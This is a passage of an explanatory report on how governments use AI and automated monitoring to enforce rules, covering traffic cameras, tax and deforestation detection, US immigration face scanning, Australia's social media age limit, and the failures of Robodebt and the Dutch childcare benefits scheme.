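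A government must also be willing to enforce the rule. Israel's Health Ministry knew which Covid patients had refused to help contact tracers but hardly ever acted against them, so better detection would not have improved enforcement.

Voters may also object to the monitoring itself. In a British study reported by Computer Weekly, only one in ten people supported national security agencies using predictive tools. Marion Oswald, who co-wrote the study, said that collecting data without consent is intrusive even if a machine does the analysis and nobody looks at the results. But public opposition can restrain only the uses of AI that people know about, and intelligence agencies disclose very little about theirs.

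## Which rules do governments now enforce with AI?

Most rules that governments enforce with AI are older than the technology. In each of the five cases below, software searches images or records for people who may be breaking an existing law, and officials decide what to do about them. Brazil's satellite system dates from 2004 and is much simpler than current AI, but it does the same job and has the best evidence of its effects.

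| Place and rule | Why enforcement was weak | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| New South Wales: drivers may not hold a phone | An officer had to see the phone | Roadside cameras photograph drivers, and software picks out likely offenders |
| France: owners must declare swimming pools for property tax | Officials relied on owners to declare them | Software finds pools in aerial photographs and compares them with tax records |
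| Brazil: clearing Amazon forest requires a permit | Officers learned of clearings late, often from a hotline | Software compares satellite images and marks new clearings |
| Delhi: firms may not cut their tax with fake invoices | Fake firms looked genuine on paper, and inspectors were few | Software picks out suspicious firms from their tax returns |
| United States: the government may deport people without legal status | Agents could not tell a stranger's name or status by looking | Phones match faces to government records, and cameras log number plates |

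### Phones at the wheel

New South Wales uses cameras to catch drivers who use their phones illegally. The cameras photograph passing vehicles with an infrared flash. Software then discards the images of drivers who are doing nothing wrong, and staff check the rest, according to the motorists' organisation NRMA. Police in the state issued about 37,500 notices for illegal phone use in all of 2018, according to the motoring site carsales. In a three-month trial, the cameras photographed more than 8.5 million vehicles and caught over 100,000 drivers. The state began fining drivers on camera evidence in March 2020.

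The state's original goal was to check each registered vehicle at least 20 times a year on average, WhichCar reports. For 7.5 million vehicles, that means 150 million checks a year, far more than police could make by eye. Even so, the chance of catching any one offence is low. If a car makes 1,000 trips a year and its driver holds a phone throughout each one, the cameras would catch the driver on about 2 per cent of trips. At A$434 per offence, the expected fine is less than A$9 a trip, although drivers also collect demerit points and can lose their licence as a result.

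Drivers seem to have responded anyway. The cameras caught as many as one driver in 400 when enforcement began and one in 1,200 in 2025, according to figures from the state's transport secretary, Josh Murray, in the Shepparton News. The trial had caught about one in 85, which suggests an even larger fall, but the trial cameras may have been on different kinds of road.

South Australia's cameras detected about 1,300 drivers a day when they started operating in June 2024. For three months the police sent only warning letters, and detections fell to about 350 a day, according to the Premier of South Australia. After six months of fines, the total fall was 86 per cent. Most of the drivers who stopped therefore did so before any fines were issued, once they knew that the cameras could detect them and that fines were coming.

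Both states count offences only where they have cameras, and some drivers probably put the phone down at a known site and pick it up again further on. The figures are therefore good evidence of compliance in front of cameras but weaker evidence of compliance on other roads. They also don't measure crashes. Murray says the programme has saved lives, but the state's best-known estimate, that it would prevent roughly 100 serious crashes over five years, came from modelling that officials cited before the fines began.

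Since July 2024 the state has also used the same cameras, at little extra cost, to fine people for not wearing seat belts properly. The NRMA reports that the state issued almost 70,000 of these fines, worth A$32 million, in the first seven months of 2025, and that in 88 per cent of cases the person was wearing a belt, but incorrectly. A police officer might have let many of them off with a warning. The NRMA has since called for changes to the seat-belt laws, which suggests that people tolerate a strict rule more easily when the police enforce it only occasionally.

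### Swimming pools from the air

French homeowners pay more property tax if they have a permanent pool, and they are supposed to declare it. A report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, describes how the tax authority now looks for undeclared pools. France's mapping agency photographs the whole country from the air every three years, in enough detail to show objects 25 centimetres across. Software traces the outlines of pools and buildings and compares them with tax records. An official checks every mismatch, and the authority then asks the owner to declare the pool.

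A trial that began in nine departments (administrative districts) in 2021 found more than 20,000 undeclared pools and brought in €10 million. After extending the search to the rest of mainland France, the authority had contacted more than 120,000 owners by June 2023 and expected to collect about €40 million more. The project's total budget is €35 million, so it has probably paid for itself.

More than 60 per cent of the software's detections are wrong. It mistakes farm tarpaulins and solar panels for pools and roofs, and sometimes assigns a pool to the neighbour whose house is closer. The tax authority chose this error rate because a stricter setting would have missed more real pools. If the same rate applied to the national search, officials had to look at about 300,000 images to find 120,000 pools. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours of work, or about 16 people for a year, whereas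 without the software they would have had to search the whole country.

These mistakes mainly create extra work for officials, who discard the false detections before anybody receives a letter. Officials also have to resolve cases where a photograph isn't enough. For example, a pool is taxable if its owner could not move it without demolishing it, and officials often have to ask the owner whether it can be moved.

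Owners who hid a pool could once save money even if they were eventually caught. The tax authority can charge no more than four times the annual tax, plus a €150 fine for failing to declare, so someone who hid a pool for ten years and then paid the maximum still saved six years of tax, minus the fine. With new photographs every three years, the authority should find most new pools before the owner has saved anything. This makes the penalty a much better deterrent without any change to the law.

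It is unclear how much of the money depended on AI. France Urbaine, an association of large cities, told the parliamentary inquiry that the results should be compared with what the same budget would have achieved through ordinary inspections, but nobody seems to have made that comparison. The inquiry's report said it was too early for a full assessment. The amounts collected also do not show whether people who build pools now declare them without being asked, which would be the best evidence of compliance.

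### Clearings in the Amazon

Brazilian law allows most private landowners in the Amazon to clear no more than 20 per cent of their property, and only with a permit. Officials have estimated that over 90 per cent of clearing is illegal. Ibama, the federal environmental agency, once relied on its own intelligence and on tips from the public to find illegal clearing (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon*, 2023). By the time officers arrived, the people responsible had often left and taken their machinery.

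In 2004 Brazil introduced DETER, a system that compares satellite images of the same place over time and issues an alert where forest has disappeared. Ibama uses the alerts to decide where to send officers. In Becker's terms, faster detection raised both the probability of catching people in the act and the size of the penalty, because officers who find a tractor at work can seize or destroy it.

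Deforestation fell by nearly 85 per cent in less than a decade. But Brazil adopted other conservation policies over the same period, and crop prices also affect how much forest people clear, so the fall alone is weak evidence that DETER worked. Comparing places with more and less enforcement doesn't isolate its effect either, because officers go where people are cutting down trees, and the places with the most fines therefore tend to have the most deforestation.

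Assunção and colleagues used cloud cover to get around this. DETER cannot detect clearing under clouds, so a cloudy municipality gets fewer alerts and fewer visits for the same amount of clearing. They followed 521 municipalities from 2006 to 2016 and compared each with itself in other years, adjusting for rainfall and temperature, which could affect both the clouds and the clearing. They measured deforestation with a separate annual survey that uses sharper, dry-season images, and adjusted for any clouds in those images.

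Ibama issued fewer fines in a municipality in its cloudier years. The researchers used this variation to estimate that 50 per cent more enforcement in one year reduces clearing by 25 per cent the next. The method would exaggerate the effect if people cleared land where they knew clouds would hide them, but it is still much stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison. It cannot show whether fines and seizures deterred people or losing a tractor left them unable to clear more land.

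The alerts only help if the government wants to act on them. An earlier draft of the study, *DETERring Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2019), noted that the federal government had proposed cutting its support for environmental monitoring and enforcement by up to half. Under President Jair Bolsonaro, Ibama's enforcement weakened while the satellites kept working. Annual clearing rose to about 13,000 square kilometres in 2021, the most in 15 years. By 2024 it had fallen by more than half, after a new government restored enforcement.

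### Delhi's fake firms

Under a value added tax, a firm subtracts the tax it has paid to suppliers from the tax it has charged customers. A firm that has charged ₹100,000 in tax can therefore halve its bill with an invoice showing that it paid ₹50,000 in tax to a supplier. Some suppliers exist only on paper and make their money by selling such invoices. *Catching Value Added Tax evaders in Delhi using Machine Learning* (Mahajan, Mittal and Reich, 2019) cites press estimates that Delhi lost about $300 million a year this way.

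*Is Model Accuracy Enough?* (Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained on several years of tax returns to recognise fake firms. The researchers predicted that at least three-quarters of the 400 firms it rated most suspicious would be fake. The tax department then sent inspectors to firms it had flagged, and the paper reports that the model was accurate in the field too.

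The researchers had also kept a random group of firms off the inspection list to estimate what would have happened without inspections. The inspections led to no significant increase in cancelled registrations or in tax recovered. Without the comparison group, the department could have credited the model with every cancelled registration.

Barwahwala and colleagues give two reasons. One is selection bias. A model that learns from cases an agency has already caught may become very good at finding the kind of firm the agency would have caught without it. The other is that the model fitted poorly into the department's existing procedures, the problem Bullock and colleagues describe.

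The penalty was also weak. The department cancelled a fake firm's registration, which does little harm to the people behind it if they can register another. Ecuador's tax authority instead pursued the customers of fake firms, which are real businesses with bank accounts and something to lose. *Ghosting the Tax Authority* (Carrillo, Donaldson and colleagues, 2022) found that this recovered substantial tax. Delhi might have gained more from pursuing these customers than from improving its model.

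### Immigration enforcement in the United States

The US government has long had the power to deport people who are in the country illegally, but it first has to find them among more than 300 million others. In 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave its officers a phone app called Mobile Fortify. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, an officer photographs a person's face, and the app sends the picture to a matching service run by the border agency. If there is no match, the officer can photograph the person's fingerprints and search another database.

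DHS agents can use a face-scanning app to search more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App* reports from an official document that people cannot refuse a scan and that the government keeps the photos for 15 years, even those of US citizens. ICE also plans to let local police use the technology, potentially giving more than a thousand agencies access, according to Cox's *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (2026).

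ICE has also deployed 12 AI applications and is linking data from its separate divisions, according to Kimery (2026) in *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands*. The agency has analysed voter data on a large scale and plans to move the results into ELITE, a system made by the software company Palantir, according to Kimery (2026) in *ICE voter data, nonprofit investigations expose expansive surveillance machinery*. States collected the voter data to run elections, so this is an example of function creep, the use of a tool or dataset for purposes other than the one it was introduced for.

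Licence-plate readers can show where a car has been without anyone following it. Flock Safety sells these cameras to thousands of US police forces, which can search one another's records. In 2025, journalists found that local officers had been searching the network on behalf of immigration agents, so a federal agency can benefit from cameras that towns bought to catch car thieves. *ICE License Plate Readers* (Immigration Analytics, 2026) describes an investigation that found ICE officers were also scanning plates at random despite their department's privacy limits. However, a plate identifies only a car's registered owner, not who is driving it or whether that person is in the country legally.

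Officials have said little about this in public. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, told reporters in October 2025 that it would not "confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods". In internal documents reported by 404 Media, the department justifies the app by claiming that it reduces the time and effort needed to identify people compared with manual methods.

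Critics doubt the app's accuracy and the safeguards around it. Nine Democratic senators asked ICE to stop using it in September 2025, warning that such technology is often inaccurate, particularly for people of colour. In November a coalition led by the privacy group EPIC (2025) called the app's use in the field reckless. WIRED reported that the app cannot reliably verify who somebody is, and that officials approved it after DHS had dismantled its central privacy reviews. A wrong match could have serious consequences, because ICE has told Congress that officers may trust a match over a birth certificate, according to Bennie Thompson, a senior Democratic congressman.

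Agents had used Mobile Fortify 100,000 times by early February 2026. This shows that they used the tool widely, but not how many matches were correct or how many arrests depended on them. ICE also received about $75 billion in extra funding in July 2025 and hired thousands of officers, so a rise in arrests would not show that the app caused it. A useful evaluation would compare similar field offices that received the app at different times. For now, outsiders lack even basic information. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE have failed to meet even the minimal disclosure standards set by the Trump administration.

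### Checking local officials

Governments also use automatic monitoring to check their own staff. China's central government judged local officials partly on air quality but relied on those officials to measure it. When it declared a "war on pollution", local officials had a reason to report cleaner air than their cities had. The central government then installed monitors that sent their readings automatically, starting at different times in different cities.

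*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) made 654 comparisons of readings from just before and just after each switch. The switch would not change the air that day, so a sudden jump in the readings would mean that the earlier numbers were wrong. Reported levels of PM10, a measure of small airborne particles, rose immediately by an average of 35 per cent and stayed higher.

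Greenstone and colleagues found that under-reporting was worse in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air. The false figures also harmed residents. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose after the switch, which suggests that people had protected themselves too little because they believed the official numbers.

These monitors are simple sensors, not AI, but the study is strong evidence that automation can make it easier for a government to monitor its own officials. It does not show that the air got cleaner as a result. Officials also found new ways to cheat. In 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton into monitors to lower the readings, and courts later sent several of them to prison.

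A central government depends on local officials to carry out most of its decisions, so better control over them can help it enforce more policies in every other area. This control could matter more than any single camera network, but researchers have studied it far less than the monitoring of citizens.

### New rules are the hardest to find

All five main cases involve old rules that governments now enforce better, or are trying to. China's air monitors belong to a second category, monitoring officials. A third category would be new rules that governments wrote because technology had made them enforceable, but it has the least evidence of the three.

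One reason is that new rules are harder to study. When a government enforces an old rule better, researchers can compare offences before and after, as in New South Wales, but a new rule has no earlier record of offences. Researchers would also have to show that lawmakers would not have adopted the rule without the technology, which is difficult because governments adopt new rules for many reasons at once.

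New rules may also be rarer because, once a system works, the easiest next step is to apply it to other existing laws. New South Wales went from checking drivers for phone use to checking for seat belts as well, and France is extending its search from pools to undeclared buildings, starting with a third of its departments.

Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media accounts is the clearest candidate for a new rule. It took effect in December 2025 and depends on platforms being able to estimate their users' ages.

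## Did AI age checks make Australia's social media ban enforceable?

Australia's law requires social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to stop people under 16 from having accounts. When it took effect on 10 December 2025, the country's online safety regulator, eSafety, judged that it covered ten platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Most large platforms already had a minimum age of 13, but they generally relied on the date of birth that users typed in. eSafety told them this would no longer be enough and that they would need age assurance, which means any method of checking or estimating a user's age, including AI estimates from a face.

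Parliament passed the law in November 2024, before anyone had finished testing whether these methods would work. The team running the government's technology trial reported in June 2025 that there were "no significant technological barriers" to the ban, according to Cliffipedia's *Online Safety Amendment*. Its final report that August was also positive, though the team found no single method that suited every service. Lawmakers therefore adopted the rule because they expected age estimation to work. The trial could not show how thoroughly the platforms would use the tools.

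### How software estimates an age

To estimate age from a face, developers train a neural network on photographs of people whose ages they know. The network learns which visual patterns go with which ages and uses them to estimate the age of a new face. Unlike face recognition, this does not require identifying the person.

Software can also estimate age from behaviour. According to *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses AI to search the text of profiles and posts for hints of a user's age, such as a mention of their year at school or a birthday party. This lets a platform check every account without asking anyone for a selfie. But new accounts offer few clues, as do children who only watch videos.

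Two children born on the same day can look years apart, so even good age-estimation software makes mistakes. The table shows how many people of each age would pass a single face check if the software's estimates followed a bell curve centred on the true age, with about two-thirds falling within 18 months of it.

| True age | Pass if the cut-off is 16 | Pass if the cut-off is 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 12½ | 1% | under 0.1% |
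| 13½ | 5% | 0.1% |
| 14½ | 16% | 1% |
| 15½ | 37% | 5% |
| 16½ | 63% | 16% |
| 17½ | 84% | 37% |
| 20½ | 99.9% | 95% |

These numbers are invented, but any age-estimation system makes most of its mistakes near the cut-off. A small error can let a 15-year-old pass as 16, while a ten-year-old passes only if the software overestimates their age by six years. A platform can catch more 15-year-olds by requiring an estimate of 18 or over, but it would then reject most 16- and 17-year-olds, who are allowed to have accounts and would need another proof of age.

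A child who can retake the check is much more likely to pass. In March 2026, eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) reported that some platforms had let under-16s repeat the same check until they got a result of 16 or over. In the example, a child of 14½ passes one check in six, so with five independent attempts the chance of passing at least once is 58 per cent. Photographs of the same face are not really independent, but a child can change the lighting or put on make-up between attempts.

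### Why the duty falls on companies

The law sets no penalty for children who have accounts, or for their parents. In Becker's terms, a child's expected punishment is zero, so the rule affects children only if platforms close their accounts or refuse them new ones.

Supervising the companies behind ten platforms takes much less work than supervising a million children, and few voters would want 13-year-olds fined. The pandemic rules on home working in Belgium, Portugal, Germany and France likewise put most of the burden on employers, who were easier to check than their workers. But platforms also have an incentive not to comply, because the children they remove are future adult customers.

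Breaches are hard to prove because a company breaks the law only if it fails to take reasonable steps to prevent underage accounts. A 13-year-old having an account is not enough. eSafety has to consider all of the company's steps together, and a court then decides whether they were reasonable. An investigator could find dozens of underage accounts in an afternoon and still need months to build a case.

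### Fewer accounts, almost as much use

The best evidence so far comes from eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), an evaluation published on 31 July and designed with Stanford University's Social Media Lab. Researchers surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, and a parent of each, just before and around the start of the ban. They followed up with 1,021 of these families in March and April 2026. The results below cover the 803 children who were still under 16.

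| Share of children aged 10 to 15 | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Used at least one restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Had an account on at least one | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had a YouTube account | 33.2% | 23.3% |
| Had a Snapchat account | 28.6% | 23.3% |
| Had a TikTok account | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Had an Instagram account | 21.6% | 19.3% |
| Had a Facebook account | 12.4% | 11.2% |

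About a fifth fewer children had an account, although the falls for Instagram and Facebook were too small to rule out chance. Use fell much less. Continued use does not necessarily breach the law, because the law covers accounts and children can watch YouTube without one. But it matters for the policy's effectiveness, since most of the harms that worried lawmakers come from using social media.

The evaluation had no comparison group of children outside the ban. The children were also a few months older at the second survey, and older children are more likely to have accounts, so the ban may have reduced ownership by more than the figures suggest. But some children may have become less willing to admit to having an account.

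An earlier survey of 898 parents found a larger fall, from 49.7 to 31.3 per cent. It covered slightly younger children, but parents may also have become less aware of what their children were doing. In the later evaluation, the share of parents who did not know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3 to 33.3 per cent.

### What happened to 4.7 million accounts?

By mid-December 2025, platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That number seems hard to reconcile with the survey, which found that the share of children with any account fell by ten percentage points. Australia has roughly two million children aged 10 to 15, so a fall of that size means only about 200,000 of them no longer had an account.

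The two figures measure different things. eSafety points out that many children had accounts on several platforms, and that platforms also had to remove unused accounts. Some companies offer several services through one login, so a platform could restrict a child's access to a service the child had never tried to use. The survey counted a child as an account holder if they had at least one account on a platform they had used in the past four weeks, so a child who lost three accounts and kept a fourth was still counted.

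The survey's figures for all ten platforms add up to about 136 accounts per 100 children before the ban and 110 afterwards, counting at most one account per child on each platform. For two million children, that is a fall from 2.7 million accounts in recent use to 2.2 million. Platforms removed 4.7 million accounts, more than children of this age seem to have been actively using. Many of the removed accounts must therefore have been dormant or duplicates, or have belonged to people outside the age group, and children replaced some of the rest. The number of removals shows that platforms acted, but it is a poor measure of how many children they kept out.

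### Weak tools, or weak use of them?

Of the children who still had accounts, 50.2 per cent said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37.1 per cent said they had listed a false age, and 18.2 per cent said the platform had estimated their age wrongly. Children could give more than one reason for still having an account. Few needed a VPN, which hides a user's location, or help from a parent.

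The biggest problem was that platforms often did not check ages at all, which more accurate software would not fix. eSafety also found that some platforms had prompted children who had already declared themselves under 16 to take an age check. Those children could then keep their accounts if the check wrongly put them at 16 or older.

The Straits Times' *Australia toughens kids’ social media ban, doubles potential penalties for tech firms* (2026) reports that an industry body for companies that supply age checks likewise blamed platforms' weak use of the tools. Its members sell those tools, and some evidence suggests that the tools were a problem too. AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) describes a survey by the data company Pureprofile in which only 31 per cent of children had ever had their face scanned to check their age, and close to half of those said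 they had been able to pass as over 16.

If that rate is typical, scanning every child once would still let about half of them through. The rate is far higher than the table above would predict for most ages, which suggests that children were retrying, using someone else's face or otherwise fooling the software. Platforms could make this harder by limiting attempts and combining face scans with evidence from users' behaviour. The Australian results therefore show how age estimation performed when run by companies with little reason to use it strictly, not the best it can do.

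### Larger fines and a threatened court case

In March 2026 eSafety was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and hoped to decide on at least some enforcement action by mid-year. In June the government announced it would double the maximum penalty from A$49.5 million to A$99 million. It also proposed letting the regulator demand evidence from app stores and age-check companies and obtain platforms' board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*).

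The House of Representatives passed the bill on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Australia*. On 20 October the communications minister, Anika Wells, told Bloomberg that the regulator, eSafety, was using its new powers to prepare a Federal Court case over all five services. eSafety had not yet filed the case. *Meta Sued in Australia Over Alleged Harm to Children* (de Guzman, 2026) also reported the government's plan to act against Meta, as well as a separate class action against the company.

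Reports differ on the current maximum fine. InternetUA's *Австралія готує судові позови проти Facebook, TikTok та YouTube* (2026), citing Bloomberg, says it has already doubled and puts it at A$109.2 million, while ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) still gave A$49.5 million in November. The bill set the new maximum at 60,000 "penalty units", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Australia periodically raises the value of a unit, which probably explains why the doubled maximum rose from A$99 million to A$109.2 million.

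Either amount is small for these companies. Meta's revenue in 2024 was more than US$160 billion, so a fine of A$99 million, or about US$68 million, would equal less than four hours of revenue. Deterrence also depends on the chance of paying a fine, and no platform appears to have paid one by the time Wells spoke, ten months into the ban. The power to demand internal emails could deter companies more than the larger fine, because it helps the regulator prove what a company knew and chose not to do.

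In November Parliament passed a separate law, the Digital Duty of Care Act, that went much further. It requires platforms to reduce foreseeable harms and allows fines of up to 5 per cent of global revenue (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk*). For Meta, the maximum fine would be more than US$8 billion.

### Countries that followed Australia

Other governments began copying the rule before they could know whether it worked. In November 2025 Malaysia said it would bar under-16s from social media, and Denmark's government agreed on a minimum age of 15, though parents could approve exceptions. France's lower house voted for a limit of 15 in January 2026. Spain and Indonesia announced limits of 16 in the following two months.

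Britain announced its plans in June 2026, after eSafety reported that many children still had accounts. Its restrictions would go further than Australia's by also affecting gaming and live-streaming platforms. Weak early results have not stopped other governments from planning restrictions, but these announcements show only that governments want to try the policy.

### Repeal or stronger identification?

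Children evaded earlier limits on gaming in both South Korea and China, but only South Korea dropped its limit. From 2011 the country barred under-16s from online games between midnight and 6 a.m., using national registration numbers to check their ages. Children borrowed their parents' numbers or played mobile games that the law did not cover, and parliament voted to abolish the rule in 2021. China found children playing on adults' accounts and responded with stricter time limits and tighter real-name registration. The games company Tencent added face scans to catch children using an adult's login.

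Australia has so far moved towards stronger enforcement. About 68 per cent of parents supported the age limit before it began, and about as many still did three months later despite its poor results. The government defended the ban by comparing it to minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). The comparison is fair in that a law can be worth having even if many teenagers break it. But a shop assistant can usually see that a customer is an adult, while a platform has to check or estimate everyone's age to find the children.

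The Institute of Public Affairs' *Coercive new powers for eSafety to enforce u16 social media ban* (2026) objects that the government is responding to a bad law's failure with more coercive powers. Those powers target companies, but companies may respond by asking more of their users. Meta wants phone operating systems or app stores to provide a single age signal to every app. This would spare people repeated checks and make it harder for children to find a platform with lenient checks. It would also require recording an age for everyone with a phone, and governments could use the same signal to enforce any other age limit.

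Platforms can get stronger proof of age without learning a user's name. The European Commission has developed an app that can confirm that a user is over a given age without sharing their identity or date of birth. Someone still has to check an identity document before issuing that proof, and a child can get around the check by borrowing a parent's phone.

Australian law forbids platforms from making government identification the only way to prove age. This protects people who have no documents or do not want to show them, but it also means platforms must keep offering less certain methods, such as face estimation. A formal review of the law must begin before December 2027, and reviewers will have to consider whether to keep that protection if many children still have accounts.

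## What goes wrong when enforcement is automatic?

When age-estimation software mistakes a 17-year-old for a 15-year-old, the teenager has to prove their age another way. Mistakes do more damage when a government uses software to demand money from people or to stop their benefits. Even when the software's error rate is low, most of the people it flags may have done nothing wrong.

### Why most of the people flagged can be innocent

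Suppose an agency uses software to check 1,000,000 people, and 1 in 1,000 of them is breaking the rule (the base rate). The software catches 95 per cent of the offenders and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It flags 950 of the 1,000 offenders and 9,990 of the 999,000 people who obeyed, so only about 9 per cent of the people it flags broke the rule.

The same software does much better when more people break the rule.

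| Base rate | Offenders flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |

Successful deterrence makes automated flags less reliable. In New South Wales, the share of drivers caught holding a phone fell from as many as one in 400 to one in 1,200. If the software's error rates stayed the same, the number of innocent drivers it flagged for each guilty one roughly tripled.

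A high share of wrong flags is tolerable if someone checks each flag before acting on it, as French tax officials do with swimming pools. In the example, the million automated checks cost £300,000 at £0.30 each. Having an official who costs £30 an hour spend an hour on each of the 10,940 flags would add about £328,000, more than doubling the bill.

An agency can avoid that expense by sending every flagged person a demand for £500 and waiting for complaints. If each innocent person spends five hours finding documents and writing letters, they lose about 50,000 hours in total, none of which appears in the agency's accounts. Some innocent people will pay just to end the matter. If one in five does, the agency collects about £1 million from them and at most £475,000 from people who broke the rule.

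Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, warn that individuals facing a highly automated government can defend themselves only in their own time. People also need to know what they are accused of. Katyal (2022), in *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a woman in West Virginia with severe developmental disabilities whose Medicaid funding fell from $130,000 to $72,000 after a contractor began using a proprietary algorithm. She won in court, partly because the contractor had not disclosed which factors the algorithm used.

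An agency that looks only at compliance might not notice any of this. Polinsky and Shavell are right that punishing innocent people weakens deterrence, but the effect is tiny here because breaking the rule raises a person's chance of being flagged from 1 to 95 per cent. The rule can deter people effectively even when most of those it penalises are innocent, particularly if they have to prove their innocence afterwards, as with Moscow's quarantine fines.

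### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, tried to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Entitlement depended on what a person earned each fortnight. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) describes how the scheme compared fortnightly earnings records with annual income figures from the tax office. When the two did not match, the software could spread the annual figure evenly across the year.

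A student might earn A$26,000 in six months of full-time work, then stop working and claim benefits for the other six months, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging spreads those earnings across the whole year, at A$1,000 a fortnight. The student now seems to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits, and the software calculates a debt.

People whose earnings vary are the most likely to need benefits for part of a year, so robodebt's income averaging failed for the people it was meant to assess. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness to the later inquiry, made this point in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, and found that averaging contradicted decades of social security policy. Running the check again would not have helped, because the same annual figure would have produced the same false debt.

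According to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, the inquiry found that officials had previously used averaging "relatively seldom", usually with the recipient's agreement and other supporting evidence. Robodebt removed most of the work of getting that agreement and evidence. The department wrote to people about the mismatch and asked them to explain it. If they did not reply or could not find their payslips, it could treat the average as their real income. In practice, people had to disprove debts that the government should have had to prove. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes that the scheme covered payments going back to 2010–11, so some people needed payslips more than five years old.

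The Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them. Some people may have been overpaid, but averaging their income could not show who had been or how much they owed.

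The inquiry, a Royal Commission, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. It also heard that officials had ignored advice that the scheme might be illegal. In June 2026 a judge approved a further A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. The government had hoped to recover a little over A$1 billion through the scheme. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, and reports that some victims went without food or died by suicide.

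Robodebt used no machine learning. The Royal Commission described a set of business rules with "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action", as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. A more advanced algorithm could not have recovered fortnightly earnings from an annual total, so the department needed better records, or staff to ask employers for them.

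### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used machine learning, but much of the harm came from rules that people had written. The Netherlands pays childcare benefits in advance and works out the final amount later, so parents may have to repay some of the money. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a "risk classification model" that the authority introduced in 2013 to select claims for investigation. The model learned from past examples of correct and incorrect claims and used a few dozen indicators, according to the privacy association IAPP.

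One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Another was income, and the model gave people on low incomes higher risk scores, according to NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* (2021). This may have been partly because the benefit covered up to 96 per cent of childcare costs for the poorest families and 33.3 per cent for the richest. A mistake on a poor family's claim could therefore involve more money, which those families were also the least able to repay.

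When the model selected a claim, the authority suspended payment and a civil servant reviewed the case. Amnesty International found that the reviewers received no information about why the model had given a claim a high score. Parents had to send more evidence, but the authority often refused to tell them what was missing. The authority also had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to find fraud whether or not there was any.

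The authority then applied rules that had nothing to do with machine learning. It could reclaim everything a family had received because of a missing signature or a late contribution to the childcare fees. The law did not require this all-or-nothing approach, but the courts upheld it for years. In DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of 'discrimination' after childcare benefits scandal* (2021), the administration scholar Bert Marseille objects that parents could have to repay €10,000 because they could not account for €10. If the authority had labelled a parent a fraudster and was reclaiming more than €3,000, it also assumed, without checking, that the parent had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and it did not let them repay in instalments.

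| Step | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to check | Fixed rules comparing two sets of records | Machine learning, alongside fraud investigations run by people |
| Deciding whether they owed money | Income averaging, unless they supplied better evidence | Civil servants |
| Setting the amount | Formula | All-or-nothing rule applied by officials |
| Proving the case | Left largely to the recipient | Left largely to the parent |

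It is unclear how many of the victims the model selected. The case that first exposed the scandal involved families who used a childminding agency that human investigators had targeted. Amnesty International says the algorithm was only one part of the affair. A fairer model would have led the authority to investigate different families, but the all-or-nothing rule would still have ruined them.

A parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. The data protection authority had already found the tax authority's use of parents' dual nationality "unlawful, discriminatory, and therefore improper", according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020).

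The government had treated honest parents as fraudsters without examining their cases properly, and the number of victims is still disputed. By mid-2021, 42,000 parents had come forward, and the government had promised at least €30,000 to everyone it had wrongly accused. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that an investigation by the newspaper NRC found that at least 20,000 people who received compensation were not really victims. At €30,000 each, that comes to at least €600 million. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds that these mistakes delayed help for the real victims.

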